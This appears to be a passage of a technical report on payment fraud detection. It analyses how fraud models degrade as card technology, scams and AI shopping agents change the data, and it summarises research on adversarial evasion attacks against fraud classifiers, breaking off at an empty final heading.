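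Longer records for American debit cards fit the account less well. Hayashi (2025) found in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* that the counterfeit fraud rate on networks such as Visa and Mastercard did not decline after the migration. Remote fraud rose gradually over a decade rather than surging, according to Hayashi (2025) in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*. Hayashi (2026) reports in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* that from 2021 to 2023 the in-person rate fell on networks such as Visa and Mastercard but rose on smaller ones, while the remote rate kept rising on both.

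The entry mode feature records whether the terminal read a chip, a stripe or a contactless signal. As chips spread, fewer payments are read from a stripe, which is covariate shift. A stripe reading on a card that has a chip should also become more suspicious, which is strict concept drift. The American figures suggest that European experience may not predict the size of either change.

A tokenised card number is a substitute that a phone or an online shop stores in place of the real one. Card companies and merchants told the ECB that tokens had helped reduce online fraud, and the Kansas City Fed lists them among the measures that reduced it in Australia and France. Both countries adopted several measures together, so how much tokens alone contributed is unclear.

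Tokens may change a model's inputs more than they change the fraud rate. Aggregated features, such as the number of purchases that day, depend on recognising the same card each time. If a customer pays with a phone, a watch and a card stored at a shop, a system that identifies cards by the number it receives may treat them as three cards with short histories. The daily count would then be too low for genuine customers, and "no previous purchases" would stop being a sign of fraud. These changes combine covariate shift with strict concept drift. A bank could avoid most of this by mapping every token back to the account, but a shop that sees only the token could not.

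Wallets also make remote and in-person fraud harder to tell apart, because once a criminal has registered a stolen card on a phone, the payment looks like an ordinary tap in a shop. UK Finance puts contactless fraud at £46.8 million in 2025, up 8%, but that total includes both cards and phones.

### Payments the customer authorises

In an authorised push payment scam, the criminal persuades the account holder to send the money. British losses to such scams rose from £421 million in 2020, the first year with comparable data, to £576 million in 2025, or 45% of all the payment fraud that UK Finance recorded. In the European Economic Area, manipulation of the payer made up 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. The share of card fraud that involved manipulation grew from 6% in early 2022 to 9% in late 2024.

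These scams lack the signals that stolen-card detectors rely on, because the genuine customer pays from their own device in their usual location and passes authentication. If scams make up a growing share of fraud, payments that fit this pattern are riskier than they used to be, which is concept drift in the strict sense. Features that describe the recipient, such as the age of the receiving account, should matter more.

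Features based on past spending can adapt to the scam. Romance scams involved 9.7 payments on average in 2025, and criminals usually start with small ones. Each payment that goes through raises the customer's average, so the next, larger one looks less unusual. UK Finance says small early payments in investment scams also make the later ones harder to detect.

The labels change as well. Victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what happened, so many of these frauds will enter the training data as genuine payments. In October 2024 Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) also made banks reimburse most victims, who have up to 13 months to claim. This gives victims more reason to report, so the recorded fraud rate could rise even if criminals do nothing differently. The PSR (2026) counted about 438,300 claims in the year to March 2026, of which 301,500 fell within the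 rules. A bank that labels every claim as fraud would train on a different P(y) from one that labels only the claims it must reimburse.

American figures can exclude this change. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) shows fraudulent credit card payments rising from 14.0 million in 2012 to 30.4 million in 2015, but it counts only payments made by an unauthorised third party.

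Instant transfers leave less time to stop a scam. In the countries with complete data, they grew from just under 10% of euro credit transfers by number in early 2022 to nearly 16% in late 2024. The EBA and ECB report that the number of instant transfers grew by 98% and the number of fraudulent ones by 175%, so the fraud rate per transfer rose by about 39%. By value, instant transfers grew by 74% and fraud by 59%, so the fraud rate per euro fell by about 9%. For a model that classifies instant transfers, P(y) is therefore higher than in 2022, and the average fraud is smaller. Since October 2025, most payment firms in the euro area have had to offer instant transfers and check that the recipient's name matches the account, so the 2024 figures may already be out of date.

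### AI-assisted fraud and AI agents that shop

Evidence that criminals use AI is easier to find than evidence of how much fraud it causes. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, the security firms BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say that criminals use AI to write convincing impersonation scams and to show fake faces during identity checks. BioCatch's data from nine British institutions show a 62% rise in scam attempts in 2025. The firms attribute the rise to social engineering and do not say how much of it involved AI. Both firms sell fraud detection, so they benefit if the threat looks large.

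If AI mainly lets criminals run more of the same scams, the result is prior shift. Faked identity checks would instead cause strict concept drift in the features describing how and when an account was opened, because passing a face check would no longer imply the same low risk.

AI agents that buy things on a user's behalf became available to consumers in 2025, for example through OpenAI's Operator. The European figures end in 2024, and the British figures for 2025 do not separate purchases by agents from purchases by people. The effect of agent purchases on fraud models has not been measured.

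The likely direction of the drift can still be worked out. A shopping agent might buy at 4 a.m. because a price has dropped, connect from a data centre instead of the customer's home, and finish a checkout page in a second. For genuine payments, this would be covariate shift. Fraudsters' automated scripts share some of these traits, so a model trained on earlier data might block many honest purchases. As agents become common, the traits would imply less risk than before, which is strict concept drift. Criminals could then hide their own scripts among the agents, which would raise the risk again.

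Agents also make the fraud label harder to define. When a fake shop deceives an agent, the customer has authorised the agent but may never have seen the purchase. One bank might record this as an authorised scam, another as an unauthorised payment, and a third as a dispute with a shop. An issuer that can identify agent purchases could start by comparing its false alarm rate on them with its rate on the same customers' other payments.

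## How much worse do fraud models get as their training data age?

Measured performance losses range from almost nothing over ten months on card payments to near-total failure within two weeks on Bitcoin transactions. No card dataset in these tests covers more than ten months, so none shows how a model trained in 2013 would perform today.

One test is to train a model once and score it on later payments. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) does this and reports much worse scores than on payments from the training period. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has aged, because the later period may be harder for any model, even one trained the day before, and some metrics fall whenever fraud becomes rarer. To separate these causes, a researcher needs to compare the old model with a freshly trained one on the same days, or use a metric that doesn't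 depend on the fraud rate.

### European card payments, 2013 to 2015

*Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) is an early measurement on real card payments. It tested models that retrain every day, using two streams of payments by European cardholders. The first runs from 5 September 2013 to 18 January 2014 and contains 21.8 million payments, 0.19% of them fraudulent. The second covers 44 days from August 2014 and contains 7.6 million payments, 0.22% of them fraudulent. The public two-day sample comes from the 2013 stream, so these results cover the months just after it.

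Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed that investigators check 100 alerts a day and that all other labels arrive after seven days. Each night a model could learn from 700 recent labels from investigators, and from delayed labels that covered every payment but were at least a week old. They trained one random forest on each set and averaged the two fraud probabilities, whereas the usual practice was to pool the labels. The table shows precision among the 100 daily alerts.

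| What the model learned from | 2013 stream | 2014 stream |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' answers only | 0.609 | 0.596 |
| 16 days of delayed labels only | 0.540 | 0.549 |
| Both, pooled in one training set | 0.563 | 0.559 |
| One model for each, averaged | 0.697 | 0.657 |

In the 2013 stream, averaging found about 13 more frauds a day than pooling. The 700 answers alone also beat 16 days of complete labels. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues think this is because the answers are fresher. But the answers also concentrate on the suspicious payments that a model has to rank well, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

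To create a sudden drift, researchers joined a month of transactions from 2013 to a month from 2014. The averaged model's precision fell from 0.788 to 0.594 when September 2014 followed October 2013, and from 0.768 to 0.675 when August 2014 followed November 2013. When August 2014 followed September 2013, precision rose from 0.598 to 0.714, so the later month was easier for the model despite the gap of almost a year. The models kept retraining after each join, so these figures include some recovery.

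In the later journal paper, which describes the five layers of control, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues extended the second stream to 296 days and 54.8 million payments. They added a frozen model, trained only on 15 days of payments at the start, and an ideal model that gets every label immediately. They measured card precision, the share of the 100 cards checked each day that thieves had used. In these runs, delayed labels took 15 days to arrive.

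| Model | 2013–14 stream | 2014–15 stream |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained daily, all labels immediate | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Retrained daily, delayed labels only | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Frozen after 15 days of training | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Retrained daily, answers and delayed labels averaged | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The frozen model in the 2013–14 column comes closest to a follow-up of the public sample. Over the next four months it found about 20 defrauded cards for every 100 checked, about a sixth fewer than the 24 found by the same kind of model retrained daily. In the longer stream, the frozen model found only one fewer per 100 than the retrained one. (The paper's results show the retrained model doing better, as its argument requires, although its text states the reverse.) These figures are averages over whole streams, so the gap may have been wider by the end.

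In the longer stream, waiting 15 days for labels lowered card precision from 0.31 to 0.24, and never retraining lowered it by only another 0.01. Much of the value of fresh data seems to disappear within two weeks. One possible reason, which the paper does not test, is that thieves often use a stolen card several times, so a model trained on yesterday's frauds may recognise the same spending pattern today. That advantage would fade in days, while more general signs of fraud would last for months.

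The card precision of all the models also rose and fell together. It was low in October 2014, the month with the fewest defrauded cards, and peaked in February 2015, the month with the most. If thieves use only 50 cards on a given day, a team that checks 100 cards cannot score above 0.50. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore also divide card precision by the best value possible that day, so a team that finds 40 of the 50 cards scores 0.80 instead of 0.40.

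### How different is one day from the next?

In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues measured covariate shift without fraud labels, using 92 days of in-shop payments on Belgian cards from March to May 2015. For each pair of days, they trained a random forest on 20,000 payments from each day to predict which day a payment came from, then tested it on another 5,000 from each. If the forest can tell the days apart, P(x), the distribution of payment features, has shifted between them.

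The days fell into four groups that almost match the calendar: working days, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and weekdays in the school holidays. A Saturday in May therefore looked more like a Saturday in March than like the Sunday that followed it. This kind of drift recurs, so it does not grow steadily as a model ages.

They then trained a new fraud model for each test week, always leaving a seven-day gap, so every model was the same age when tested. Yet the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) was 0.190, 0.288, 0.131, 0.256 and 0.131 in five successive test weeks, more than twice as high in the best week as in the worst. Adding an input for which of the four kinds of day a payment came from raised the average from 0.199 to 0.204 but lowered the score in two of the five weeks. Lucas and colleagues warn that even this gain might disappear with better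 features.

A researcher who trained one model and compared a single early week with a single late one could therefore have found that its score halved or doubled, even with no ageing. PR-AUC and ROC-AUC (the AUC of the earlier sections) also rank the weeks differently. The week of 6 April had the second-highest PR-AUC but the lowest ROC-AUC, 0.914. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (Lucas and Jurgovsky, 2020) explains that the two can differ because each axis of the ROC curve uses payments of one class only, so the curve, unlike precision, does not depend on how common fraud is.

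### A collapse in Bitcoin data

The steepest decline comes from outside card payments. Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, re-tested several models on the Elliptic dataset, a public set of Bitcoin transactions, some of them labelled licit or illicit. The dataset covers 49 time steps of about two weeks each. Maganti trained the models on steps 1 to 34, where 11.6% of labelled transactions are illicit, and tested them on steps 35 to 49 without retraining.

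A random forest did best, with an F1 of 0.821 over the whole test period, but every model, including the forest, collapsed after step 42. The illicit share of labelled transactions stayed between 7% and 15% in most steps up to 42, then dropped to 1.8% in step 43 and to 0.3% in step 46, where 3 of 960 were illicit. The forest's overall F1 is still high because about three quarters of the illicit transactions in the test period occurred by step 42. Its precision of 0.963 implies a recall of about 0.72, which is what it would get by catching 95% of the illicit transactions up to step 42 and none afterward.

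Maganti also tested GraphSAGE, a neural network that combines each transaction's features with those of the transactions linked to it. Its F1 was 0.689 when trained on only steps 1 to 34, and 0.294 when the test-period transactions and links were also visible during training, without their labels. Access to test data usually raises a score, but here it lowered it. Maganti attributes this to information flowing along links from the changed test transactions to the training ones. But Maganti also writes that no link connects transactions from different steps, so this can't have happened. A likelier cause is batch normalisation, which rescales the network's values using averages over all the transactions it processes.

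The neural networks had another advantage that a real system would not have. Maganti stopped training each one when its F1 on the test period no longer improved, so the test data helped to choose the model. The F1 of 0.689 is therefore too optimistic an estimate of performance on unseen data. This does not weaken the finding that the random forest did better, because the random forest did not have this advantage.

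### How much of the fall comes from the metric?

Because precision falls when fraud becomes rarer, F1 falls too, even if the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose a model catches 70% of illicit transactions and wrongly flags 0.5% of licit ones. If r is recall, f the false positive rate and π the illicit share, then

precision = r·π / (r·π + f·(1 − π))

F1 = 2 · precision · r / (precision + r)

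The table applies the same model to 100,000 transactions at two illicit shares close to Maganti's.

| | Illicit share 11% | Illicit share 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit transactions | 11,000 | 300 |
| Caught (70%) | 7,700 | 210 |
| Licit transactions wrongly flagged (0.5%) | 445 | 499 |
| Precision | 95% | 30% |
| Recall | 70% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

The F1 almost halves, although the model has not changed and makes nearly the same number of false alarms. An analyst would notice, because most alerts would now be wrong. But the model is no worse at telling the two classes apart, and retraining it on newer examples of the same behaviour would not restore the old F1.

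Maganti attributes the collapse to this kind of prior shift, partly because the overall distribution of features hardly changed. The paper's step-by-step figures for GraphSAGE don't fit that explanation, because prior shift doesn't change recall when the threshold is fixed, as the table shows. GraphSAGE's recall fell from 0.83 in step 35 to 0.36 in step 42, although the illicit share was still 11.1%. In step 49 the illicit share was back at 11.8%, above the training level, and recall was 0.04.

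The illicit transactions themselves must have changed, which is concept drift in the strict sense. Maganti mentions that several darknet markets closed and exchanges tightened their controls in that period. This could remove the kinds of illicit payment the model had learned and leave others. A measure of overall feature drift would barely register the change, because so few of the transactions are illicit.

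The network's ranking had failed too, so moving the threshold would not have helped. Its average precision in the last seven steps was 0.031, about what a random ordering would score with an illicit share of 3% to 4%. Maganti's recommendation to retrain instead of rescaling the scores is sound here, though the reason is new behaviour rather than a lower base rate.

These step-by-step figures appear to describe a weaker version of the network than the one that reached 0.689, since its F1 averaged only 0.381 even before the collapse. The recall of 0.013 listed for step 46 is impossible for a single run, because the step has only three illicit transactions and catching one would give 0.33. Step 49 is much better evidence because it has 112 illicit transactions.

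A random forest also performed worse on later data in *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), which used a transaction network whose illicit share falls in later steps too. Between the validation period and the later test period, average precision fell from 0.925 to 0.537 and ROC-AUC from 0.977 to 0.853. The falling illicit share could explain part of the drop in average precision, but it can't explain the drop in ROC-AUC.

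### Can detection fall while fraud stays the same?

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, reports a decline in model performance with no detectable change in P(y | x). Ozechi used the IEEE-CIS set of about 590,000 online payments from roughly six months, trained on the earliest 60%, and divided the rest chronologically into four windows of 59,054 payments, each about two or three weeks long. The fraud rates in the windows were 4.32%, 3.49%, 3.13% and 3.75%.

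The detector was an isolation forest, which learns without fraud labels. It repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a payment as suspicious if it takes few splits to separate it from the others. The frozen forest's F1 fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the last, and its PR-AUC fell by 46%. Scores kept falling from the third window to the fourth while the fraud rate rose, so the fraud rate is not the main reason for the decline.

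The frozen forest got worse mainly because frauds in the last window were harder for this kind of detector to isolate, not because the model had aged. Ozechi also trained a separate forest on each window and tested each one on all four. Every forest did worse on the last window than on the first, including the one trained on the last window. The best F1 on the last window was 0.22, so fresh training recovered 0.02 of the 0.07 that the frozen forest had lost. Frauds can become harder to isolate without any change in P(y | x), for instance if genuine payments become more varied and frauds no longer stand out.

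Ozechi concludes from two tests that the inputs shifted but the fraud pattern did not. In one test, a classifier predicts whether a payment comes from the training period or a later window, first from the features alone and then from the features plus the fraud label. If P(y | x) has changed, adding the label should improve accuracy. Accuracy was 0.68 to 0.70 without the label and the same or 0.01 higher with it, and none of the gains was statistically significant.

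This test had little chance of finding a change. Only 3% to 4% of the later payments are frauds, so the label says something unusual about very few rows. Suppose it let the classifier place every fraud in the right period, instead of 70% of them, and made no difference for genuine payments. Overall accuracy would rise by about

0.30 × 0.0375 ≈ 0.011

A more realistic improvement, from 70% to 80% on frauds, would add less than 0.004. In Ozechi's runs, the average gain from shuffled labels, which carry no information, was between −0.002 and 0.005, so a considerable change in how fraud looks could go unnoticed.

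The other test is more convincing. Ozechi trained an ordinary random forest on labelled fraud data from the training period and measured its ROC-AUC in each of the four windows. ROC-AUC rose slightly in three windows and fell by 0.004 in the other. The model trained with labels hardly got worse over about ten weeks, while the one trained without them lost a quarter of its F1 on the same payments. This does not rule out strict concept drift, because ROC-AUC can miss a change in the top alerts.

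The two forests fit a picture of mild drift. Ozechi found statistically significant shifts in 54% to 70% of the features, which sounds like a lot. With samples this large, though, the test flags a feature once its two cumulative distributions differ by about 0.6 percentage points anywhere. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a companion study that measured the size of the shifts with the population stability index (PSI). The index divides a feature's range into bins and adds up, over all bins,

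(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

It stayed below 0.07 in every window of the IEEE-CIS data, and analysts commonly treat values under 0.1 as negligible.

Results also differ greatly by model architecture, as *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) found after training on the earliest 75% of the same data and testing on the latest 25%. It proposes that banks require a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85 on later data, but that threshold comes from the result of one neural network in the experiment, so a bank with a different fraud mix has no particular reason to adopt it.

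Explanations can also get worse as a model ages, which matters to investigators who have to justify blocking a card. Ozechi ranked the features behind each of the isolation forest's decisions, replaced the top five with typical values and measured how much the score moved. The score should move a lot if the explanation is right. For the frozen forest, the average movement shrank by 9% between the first window and the last. Explanations from the old forest also described a retrained forest's decisions 23% to 28% less well than the retrained forest's own explanations did.

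*Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) found that the reasons behind a model's scores shifted more for frauds than for payments overall in Sparkov, a simulated set of card payments. With the model frozen after three months, the average distance between monthly explanations was 0.057 for frauds and 0.012 for all traffic. Part of that gap probably comes from sample size, because there were only 258 to 592 frauds a month, and the all-traffic distance rose from 0.009 to 0.017 when the sample shrank from 5,000 payments to 1,000.

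### How fast is the decline?

It would be convenient to give fraud models a half-life, the time in which a score drops to half its value. That assumes a constant rate of decay,

M(t) = M(0) · 2^(−t/h), so h = t / log₂(M(0)/M(t))

where M is the score, t the time elapsed and h the half-life. The table works out h for the declines above. The card rows compare the frozen model with the one retrained daily on delayed labels, and treat the average gap as the gap halfway through each stream.

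| Data and model | Change in score | Time | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| European cards 2013–14, random forest | 0.24 to 0.20 | 2 months | 8 months |
| European cards 2014–15, random forest | 0.24 to 0.23 | 4.5 months | 6 years |
| IEEE-CIS, isolation forest | 0.27 to 0.20 | 8 weeks | 4 months |
| Bitcoin steps 35–42, GraphSAGE | 0.78 to 0.35 | 14 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Bitcoin steps 42–43, GraphSAGE | 0.35 to 0.02 | 2 weeks | 3 days |

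The six-year half-life is calculated from a difference of 0.01 between rounded numbers, which are consistent with any half-life of three years or more. Even allowing for that, the same kind of model on payments from the same source has very different half-lives in successive years. The Bitcoin rows are stronger evidence against a fixed half-life, because they describe one network on one dataset. Its half-life fell from 12 weeks to three days when the illicit market changed.

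How fast a fraud model decays depends on outside events, which do not occur at a constant rate. Some drift is temporary, such as the changes on Saturdays and at Christmas, so a model can recover without retraining. The half-life also depends on the metric. In the worked example, F1 fell by nearly half but recall did not fall.

In card payment data from one company, a supervised fraud model that was not updated lost between a few percent and a sixth of its card precision over four to ten months, compared with one retrained on delayed labels. The data are from 2013 to 2015, before strong customer authentication and the spread of instant transfers.

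Extending this result to the present would mean extrapolating from ten months of evidence to thirteen years. The only record of comparable length in this report concerns loans. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* follows a model trained on 2008 data from the lender Lending Club. By 2018, the model's cumulative drift score had reached 26.74, above the alarm level of 20. That score measures how far the data moved and cannot be converted into a number of missed frauds.

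## What can a fraudster change, and how long does an attack keep working?

The studies in the previous section measured how models aged, but none of them attacked a model. How much further a fraudster could reduce detection depends on which inputs they can influence and whether a pattern that works today still works after the bank's next update.

### Chosen, known and hidden features

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, divide the features of a card payment into three groups:

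x = ⟨x_c, x_k, x_u⟩

The attacker chooses x_c, which includes the amount. They can see x_k, such as the card's brand, but can't change it, and they can't see x_u, which includes the card's earlier payments. A thief buying the €90 headphones could pick the price, the shop and the hour, but wouldn't know that the cardholder usually spends €25 online or that the shop had three frauds last week.

What belongs in each group depends on the attacker as well as the bank. Malware on a customer's phone can reveal past payments, which moves them from hidden to known. Earlier attacks on banking models assumed this kind of access. Lunghi and colleagues drop that assumption because infecting a phone is much harder than stealing a card, which limits how many people an attacker can target. They also cite evidence that most fraudsters ignore the cardholder's habits before their first fraud on a newly stolen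 card. In a doctoral thesis, Lunghi (2025) models fraudsters using industrial data and also finds that they know little about the cards they steal.

A fraudster can sometimes change a feature without seeing its value. For example, a thief who spends €90 adds €90 to the card's daily total without knowing what the total was. This gives far less control than setting every input to a chosen value, as Fok and colleagues did with the 2013 sample.

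### Every test costs a card

In card fraud, each test of the detector is a real purchase with a stolen card, and a refusal may get the card blocked. The fraudster can try new kinds of payment to learn what the detector accepts, which puts a card at risk, or repeat a known pattern, which brings in money but reveals little. Someone attacking an image classifier can often submit thousands of slightly different pictures before choosing one. They can also edit every pixel, and the main constraint is that a person shouldn't notice.

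*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) describes an attack on network traffic detectors that succeeds more often as it sends more probes. Against one detector, it reached on average 36% of its final success rate with 200 probes, 70% with 500 and 89% with 1,000. A single data-centre server handles about 500 connections a second, so 1,000 probes amount to two seconds of its traffic. A fraudster would need a large supply of stolen cards to make 1,000 test payments, and the bank also limits how often each card can be used.

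Attackers also get less reliable feedback in payments. Lunghi and colleagues (2023) point out that an investigator may later block a card because of a payment that was accepted, so acceptance doesn't prove that the payment escaped detection. In the network study, making 5% of the feedback wrong lowered the success rate by only 0.063 on average. Payment feedback could be wrong more than 5% of the time, and FRAUD-RLA leaves delayed feedback to future work.

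They do think fraudsters have one advantage in that their payments don't need to look normal to a person. Investigators see only the few payments that the system flags, so getting past the automatic checks is enough. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, and penalise changes to fields that investigators usually check. The disagreement matters mostly for payments that the model still sends for review, because a payment that scores low enough never reaches an investigator.

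Standard attacks are weaker under the constraints of card fraud. Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2024) tested several, and a naive attack that sampled payments at random beat all of them. A model may therefore withstand a standard attack only because the attack is weak.

### One changed payment, several changed features

Aggregated features combine information from a payment and others around it. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) worked out how to update these features when one payment changes. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, which makes fraud detection software.

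In their example, a card's total for the last hour is 1,200, including a current payment of 100. If the thief spends 50 instead, the total falls to 1,150. More generally, if the amount of a payment changes by Δ, then

- every total whose time window contains the payment changes by Δ
- every average over n payments that include it changes by Δ/n

The change therefore also affects later payments. If the card is used again that evening, its daily total will be 50 lower. If it has made 20 payments that month, its monthly average will be 2.50 lower. Changing the time of the payment can have a larger effect, because the payment may move from one window to another, which changes each window's total by the whole amount and its count by one.

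Working backward from features to payments is much harder. An attacker who wants to raise the number of payments in the last 24 hours from 5 to 12 cannot do it by editing the current payment. Seven other payments would have to move into the window, and each would change other totals. A feature-space attack can therefore produce a combination of inputs that no series of payments could create.

Melo and colleagues avoid this by changing only the raw payment and then recalculating its features. They can update sums exactly. When changing the payment's time alters which payments fall in the window, they estimate the new value, using hourly averages for busy shops and a regression model for cards with few payments. They dropped the features they couldn't estimate well, which did not significantly reduce the detector's performance. The procedure updates only the altered payment's features, so testing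 a series of frauds would also require updating the features of the card's later payments.

To limit the attacks, they gave each change a cost, based on interviews with fraud experts. The full set of changes costs 100.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of payment | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card with the same characteristics | 33 |
| Entirely different card | 49 |

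These values are illustrative. Even a random search for successful changes fooled the model between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the budget, and changing cards was especially effective. A new card resets the history the detector has built up, so an attacker's supply of cards limits both how many payments they can test and how well they can hide.

### What does protection cost when nobody attacks?

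Melo and colleagues then used adversarial training, which adds frauds altered by an attack to the training data, labelled as fraud. Their data came from a payment processor and included about 34 million online payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. They trained on the first 10 weeks, used the next 4 for validation and tested on the last 6. They do not say which year the payments come from.

The performance measure was a partial AUC, the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates of up to 1%, scaled so that a perfect model scores 1. Without attacks, the ordinary model scored 0.42, and the adversarially trained models scored 4% to 7% lower, or about 0.39 to 0.40. Under moderate attacks, the ordinary model's score fell by about 30%, which would be about 0.29. Under the strongest attacks, it did no better than random guessing.

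Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much fraud comes from attackers who adapt. Partial AUC is an average over frauds, so the break-even point is easy to estimate. Let q be the share of frauds that are attacks of this kind, L the ordinary model's loss on them, and c the cost of protection. If the protected model loses only c on every fraud, it does better overall when

q · L > c

With L = 30%, protecting a model is worth a 4% to 7% drop in performance if more than 13% to 23% of frauds are attacks. If attacks reduce the ordinary model to guessing, the threshold is only about 4% to 7%. The real thresholds are higher, because protected models also do somewhat worse under attack. Melo and colleagues don't estimate q, the share of frauds that are attacks, and it may change from month to month.

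Protection may also lower the clean score more as time passes. In a validation run, it lowered the score by only about 1%, compared with 4% to 7% on the later test weeks. But the models in the final test had also trained for longer, some of them against stronger attacks, so the larger loss can't be attributed to drift. All the attacks were simulated. The paper suggests testing a protected model on data from after a real change in fraudsters' behaviour.

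### Older attack results, from 2020 and 2021

Cartella and colleagues attacked a model trained on 1,000 German loan applications, treating the 300 rejected ones as frauds. The model caught 82 frauds, 91% of those in its test set, but each of the three attack methods could alter all 82 so that the model missed them. The study assumed that the attacker had the training data and could query the model without limit, but could not change four of the 20 fields, including age and credit history. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's current account was enough. A lender could probably check that field, so treating it as editable may overstate what an attacker could do.

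They also prepared 44 altered frauds on a surrogate model and sent them to a production system. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted 6, or 13.6%, without human review. With so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the acceptance rate runs from 6% to 27%. The two tests used different data and different models, so the gap between 100% and 13.6% doesn't measure how badly attacks transfer. It does show that a perfect score against a model on a researcher's own computer is weak evidence of how an attack will do against a working system.

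Carminati, Santini and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), tested six detectors on online bank transfers. The legitimate transfers were real, but the frauds were synthetic, designed with the help of the bank's experts. The attacker could see a month of the victim's transactions and choose the amount and timing of each fraudulent transfer. The attacker checked each planned fraud with a surrogate model and submitted only those the model classified as legitimate. Each detector could flag 1% of the month's transactions, about as many as the bank's staff could inspect.

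The abstract gives evasion rates of 60% to 100%, depending on the detector, but the lowest rate in the full results is 45%, for a system that learned from analysts' feedback. Attackers with partial knowledge of the detector did little better than those with none. Attackers with full knowledge always evaded every detector, partly because they held back any payment that the detector would have caught. Against the random forest, they gave up more than 60% of their planned frauds this way.

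The evasion rate here is the share of submitted frauds that the detector accepts. Unlike the attack success rate, it includes frauds that the detector would have missed anyway. Banksealer, the bank's own system, caught only 11.5% of ordinary synthetic frauds in validation, so it already missed about 88%. Its average evasion rate against an attacker with no knowledge was 84%, which gives no sign that the attack made its detection worse. The random forest caught 96% of ordinary frauds but had an evasion rate of 62%, so the attack did make its detection worse.

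Even the 62% may be too high. Carminati and colleagues averaged the evasion rate over victims, and their figures for stolen money imply a lower rate across all submitted frauds. When the attacker planned 1,600 frauds of €2,500 each, the surrogate let through 936 (58.5%). The reported loss of €650,507 against the random forest corresponds to only 260 accepted frauds, or 28% of those 936, while the reported evasion rate was 63%. The two rates can both be correct if frauds were more likely to escape detection when the victim had few of them submitted. The pooled 28% is more useful for estimating the bank's losses.

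The forest flagged at least one payment for 68% to 93% of victims when the attacker knew nothing about the model. A bank that froze the account after the first flag would stop the attack early.

### What did FRAUD-RLA achieve?

FRAUD-RLA is a program that learns by trial and error which payments a detector accepts. It starts with no training data and gets a reward for each accepted fraud. The detector combines a model with a rule that rejects payments with extreme values. Lunghi and colleagues tested FRAUD-RLA on simulated card payments, the 2013 card sample and artificial clusters of points. They compared it with a mimicry attack, which copies the statistical pattern of genuine payments.

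The table shows the share of all frauds accepted so far, after 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts.

| Data and detector | Outside the attacker's control | 300 | 1,000 | 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random forest | Nothing | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Simulated, random forest | All aggregated features | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Simulated, neural network | All aggregated features | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
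| 2013 cards, random forest | 75% of inputs | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 2013 cards, neural network | 75% of inputs | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.26 |

These are running averages, so they understate how often the attack was succeeding by the end. In the first row, 370 of the first 1,000 frauds succeeded, and 2,630 of the next 3,000 (88%) did.

The choice of detector mattered most. The forest and the neural network caught almost the same share of ordinary simulated frauds, 82% and 81%. When the attacker could not control the aggregated features, the forest let through 28% of the attacks and the network 97%. The forest already missed 18% of ordinary frauds, so the attack gained little against it. Results on the artificial clusters were similar. When the attacker could not control 75% of the inputs, the attack's success rate on the easy, intermediate and hard versions was 0.03, 0.07 and 0.61 against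 the forest, and 0.96, 0.88 and 0.87 against the network.

On the 2013 sample, Lunghi and colleagues chose at random which of the anonymised inputs the attacker could control. The experiment shows how the number of controllable inputs affects the attack, but not what a thief could do. They also balanced all three datasets, so the detectors' thresholds don't reflect the number of alerts a fraud team could realistically review.

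### When were the data collected?

Lunghi and colleagues published FRAUD-RLA in 2025, and the other studies in this table are older. Only Carminati and colleagues compared attackers whose data came from different periods.

| Study | Collection window | Training and test periods | Data for the attacker's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carminati and colleagues | January 2012 to August 2013, and October 2014 to February 2015 | Trained on October to January, attacked in February 2015 | 2012–13 or 2014–15 |
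| Cartella and colleagues, loans | Not given | Parts of the same 1,000 applications | None, direct access to the model |
| Cartella and colleagues, production | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Melo and colleagues | 20 weeks, year not given | First 10 weeks, last 6 weeks | None, access to the model's scores |
| Lunghi and colleagues, FRAUD-RLA | Two days in September 2013, plus generated data | No split by time reported | None |

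### How quickly does the attacker's knowledge age?

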